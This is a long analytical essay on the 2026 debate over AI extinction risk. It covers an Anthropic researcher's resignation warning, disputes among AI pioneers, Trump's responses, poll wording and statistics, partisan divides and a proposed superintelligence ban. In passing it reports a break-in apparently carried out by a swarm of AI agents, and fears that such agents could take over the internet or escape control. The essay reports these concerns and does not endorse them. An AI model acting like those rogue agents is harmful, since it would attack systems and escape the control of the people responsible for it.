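Hinton was suspicious of the companies too, but he thought they wanted less regulation, as tobacco firms had. He said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation is like a car's brakes, when it is really like the steering wheel. Ng and Hinton both thought companies were misleading the public for profit, but they disagreed about whether the companies wanted more regulation or less.

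Li asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate and complained that journalists presented open and closed models as the only two choices. The coverage of the event gives her some support. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* called her the "godmother of AI" and Hinton the "godfather", and found that they differed most sharply on work. Three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, at least one trade publication treated the loss of human control as a secondary subject in its report on a debate between pioneers.

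### Eight days in September

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon was echoing concerns others inside and outside the industry had already raised. A day earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

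Coxon went further, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and repeated his estimate that the chance of extinction within ten years is more than 10 per cent. He added that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

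After this, Hinton told the BBC that a figure of 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", and Bengio said in an interview that humanity was losing control. But in January, Goldman (2026) had reported that Bengio's new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". The two positions are compatible, because a person can believe that a safer design exists and also that companies will not wait for it. Anyone who read only the September headlines about Bengio would have missed the more hopeful part of his view.

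*Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Trump was asked on 10 September about his concerns over extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead about losing the AI race to China. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development because of AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him that weekend.

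On 14 September Trump replied in a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over the speaker that robots would not take over.

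Two days after that, Hinton briefed the senators.

### From the accord to December

Trump's public position softened faster than his posts suggested it would. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, without changing the legal definition. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether superintelligence is coming soon, but the federal term now also covers AI as ordinary as a spam filter.

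LeCun's reply to the September alarm appeared on 1 October. Forlini's headline in *Fortune* attributed to him "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, that phrase describes his attitude to the recent incidents, and he is not worried "at all" about extinction. The meaning is nearly the same, but the headline attached his most quotable words to the most alarming subject. His main target was no longer Hinton or Bengio. He called Amodei "deluded", and said that executives who announce that AI could kill everyone were running the worst marketing campaign imaginable and frightening the public. He blamed effective altruism for "paranoia" among laboratory staff.

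Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor and one of the founders of modern machine learning, was equally dismissive. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He said that society sometimes needs to discuss far-fetched things, but that it does harm when they become the dominant discourse. He called young employees who resign naive and said they know they will attract attention and enjoy feeling virtuous. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun spoke against a slowdown and, 박 reports, said that developers can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers.

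Amodei (2026) kept pressing in November, proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). Ng had made the same charge. Also in November, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

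Newsom vetoed a bill requiring annual outside audits exactly two years before Trump signed the accord. The new audits are voluntary, and the government has until 31 January 2027 to set the minimum standards for the controls, so it is too early to know how much the auditors will check.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as the one Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the figures for Leike and Sharma in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

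X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. A hundred million views therefore means far fewer than a hundred million people, some of whom scrolled past. The gap between Coxon's and Leike's view counts is so large that this hardly affects the comparison between them. Coxon, an unknown employee, may also have reached more people than Hinton, a Nobel laureate, but Hinton's 2023 warning reached most people through newspapers and television, and nobody has measured the two audiences in the same units.

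Coxon was reporting what the people who build AI believe. On that question he was a better witness than Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, and Hubinger could confirm his account while still holding a senior job at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Hubinger's post as the first time someone senior had described the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct in his own words. Coxon had no special authority on whether the employees' beliefs were true, but many viewers probably did not separate that question from whether the employees held them.

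Coxon also gave up shares in the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before they would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers part of Jordan's criticism, since Jordan says that such people claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. It also answers the suspicion, described in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, that the whole affair was fear marketing before a stock-market flotation that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the detail about the shares. That detail may have made Coxon more believable afterwards, but it cannot explain those views.

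Leike is the main difficulty for this explanation, because he was also an insider, and a more senior one. He had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI.

**Anger over data centres.** Lichtenberg looks instead at how the audience had changed. Several pollsters found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it over the summer.

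Brodeur and colleagues' experiment with bad news about electricity supports part of this. It suggests that someone angry about a power bill may be more likely to believe that AI is dangerous in other ways.

Lichtenberg also argues that Hinton had no public backlash to build on in 2023, but the polling supports this claim less well. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 per cent of Americans now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025, but the figure was 40 per cent in 2023. Hinton's audience was therefore about as negative about AI as Coxon's, but it lacked a local grievance that a politician could act on, such as a planned building or a higher bill.

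The Hugging Face break-in made the abstract warning concrete, and Amodei cited it as a reason for slowing down. It did not alarm the country by itself; most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. It probably did more to persuade insiders and executives to speak out than to make the public receptive to them. The public then learned about the attack from the September coverage.

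In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed their petition for tools to pace AI development. They had inside knowledge, the break-in had just happened, and anger about data centres was already high, but the response was still much smaller than the response to Coxon. So those three conditions together were not enough. The petition's milder wording may matter a good deal, because "deliberately pace" is harder to repeat to a friend than Coxon's "kill us all".

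The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. The related idea of an information cascade explains how this can happen even among sensible people. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and everyone who hears it forms a private judgement that is right 60 per cent of the time. The first two people endorse it in public. A third privately doubts it, but two judgements in favour and one against still leave a 60 per cent chance that it is true, so the third person reasonably endorses it too. Everyone who comes later is in the same position, so their endorsements add no information. If the claim is false, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two people will both wrongly endorse it.

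Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right or wrong. Hubinger, Marks and Benton added information because they knew the company themselves, unlike most of the millions who shared the post.

This account fits the difference between Coxon and Leike better than the others do because it allows for luck, such as an early share by the right account or a quiet news day. But it would fit almost any outcome, including one in which Sharma's post had taken off instead. Most likely, the break-in and the data centres made this kind of outburst more probable in 2026 than in 2024, and chance played a large part in deciding whose post set it off, though nobody can say how large from a single outburst.

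### What the pollsters asked

At least five pollsters published surveys on AI within three weeks of the resignation. Their headline figures differ widely, mainly because they asked different questions.

A poll from before the summer provides a baseline. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of registered voters polled for the magazine *The Argument* thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. In September a *Politico* poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human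 survival. The oldest comparable question is from YouGov (2023).

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 18% very, 25% somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 voters | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
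| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

The first three figures of 2026, 27, 63 and 73 per cent, do not show that fear of extinction nearly tripled in four months, because the poll questions were worded differently. "Likely" is a much stronger claim than "moderate risk", and a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen without expecting it. A comment under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that YouGov's wording mixes how probable people think the event is with how they feel about it. Someone who puts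 the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might sensibly be very concerned.

The totals also do not show how strong the answers were. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined *Politico*'s three groups into one figure and described it as fear. Without the people who chose "moderate", the figure is 37 per cent.

The polls agree more on what should happen next. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac asked how fast development should go, 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Politico* offered only two options, and 48 per cent wanted to pause because AI is "good enough", while 31 per cent wanted development to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll,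 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

Only a repeated question can show whether opinion moved, and the best monthly series is from Reuters/Ipsos. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The news agency's report, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), was accurate in that no earlier reading since March had been higher. But the September poll covered 1,277 adults, and if the August one was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is

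1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The rise was 3 points. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by that much about one time in nine. The true margin is probably a little wider, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population and this adds some uncertainty.

Quinnipiac's trend was flatter, with 53 per cent of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, hardly different from its March poll. Where opinion had clearly worsened, it had done so earlier. Gallup's eight-point rise came before September. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) used a Pew survey from June and found that concern was still rising among the young, who were particularly worried about job losses. YouGov had already found in 2025 that more people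 feared AI would end the human race than in March of that year.

The polls do not show that the most widely seen warning about AI extinction changed what Americans think of AI, and nearly the same is true of Hinton's warning in 2023. But no pollster asked an identical question about extinction just before and just after 8 September, which would have been the easiest way to find a change. Perhaps people already half believed the warning and began to talk about it, which would matter to a politician but not show up in a survey.

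Coxon's listeners had reason to be suspicious of the company leaders who followed him, and 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's sample had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Yet in the *Politico* poll about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it. Only 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, so Huang, Sacks and LeCun have not persuaded most of the public on that point. People can distrust Amodei with their data or jobs and still think he is frightened of AI.

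### Pioneers or party

In 2023, conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from then and now.

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The 19-point increase among liberals is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points even if each poll included only 400 liberals. Other September polls found a similar gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey for the *Economist* from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

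Trump gave Republicans a reason to disbelieve the warnings. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump grouped fear of AI with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russia. Sacks had called the people raising the alarm a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Opinion of climate scientists already divides by party, but in 2025 opinion of AI scientists mostly did not.

The timing makes it hard to blame the president's posts for the gap between liberals and conservatives. Two polls almost three years apart cannot show when the gap opened, and there are signs that it opened before the posts. In a survey that YouGov published around March 2026, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. If Trump had talked conservatives out of their fear, their figure should also have fallen,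 but it stayed where it was while the liberals' figure rose. Perhaps conservatives would have become more worried too without him, or perhaps liberals turned against AI partly because he had embraced it. The polls are consistent with either explanation.

Many of Trump's own voters disagree with him about AI risk. In a *Politico* poll conducted on the day of the "hoax" posts and the day after, 60 per cent of people who had voted for him in 2024 still saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters. Forty-four per cent of Trump's voters wanted a pause. Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, both spoke the next day at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington. Such an alignment would be hard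 to imagine on climate change.

There is much less evidence that the pioneers' disagreement divides the public. None of these polls asked respondents whether they had heard of Hinton or LeCun, let alone which of them they believed. Liberals and conservatives have also drifted apart, which would be odd if people were following the pioneers, since both groups had access to the same two Turing laureates on one side of the dispute and the same one on the other.

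The pioneers could later become part of the party divide. Hinton's warning reached the Senate through Sanders. LeCun says that the break-in was "totally preventable", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already called it the responsibility of OpenAI's management. LeCun rejects a slowdown because he thinks current systems are not clever enough to take control, while Trump rejects one because he wants to beat China. Voters who see them on the same side may not notice that their reasons differ. People's views of LeCun would then depend on their views of the president, much as happened with climate scientists.

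### What lawmakers cited

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes how members of Congress reacted to the warnings from Anthropic's insiders, and quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. The insiders' warnings prompted these reactions. Hinton had given similar warnings in public for over three years without drawing a comparable statement from Cruz.

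Sanders needed less persuading, having proposed a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned. On 9 September, the day after the post, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he was calling senators of both parties to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers as Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Max Tegmark, a well-known campaigner; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Sanders invited them rather than Coxon, whose name was widely reported that week. It seems that an unknown employee can raise an alarm, but a senator who wants colleagues to take it seriously still turns to someone with Hinton's prestige.

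On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. According to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

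The proposed agency is consistent with the comparison to the Food and Drug Administration that Hinton made to senators a week earlier. The ban cannot have come from that briefing, because Sanders had already proposed it. The agency might have come from it, but staff rarely write a bill of this size in seven days. Hinton's argument may still have helped persuade other senators to support the agency, an influence that would not show in the bill's text.

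Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. At Ai4, Hinton had asked people to drop that metaphor. He told the *Atlantic* that the slowdown the companies wanted was better than nothing but not enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators to test models. The White House accord brought in outside auditors, whom the companies will hire. Trump had publicly mocked the executives' call for regulation two weeks before he signed the accord, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. He credited no scientist on either side.
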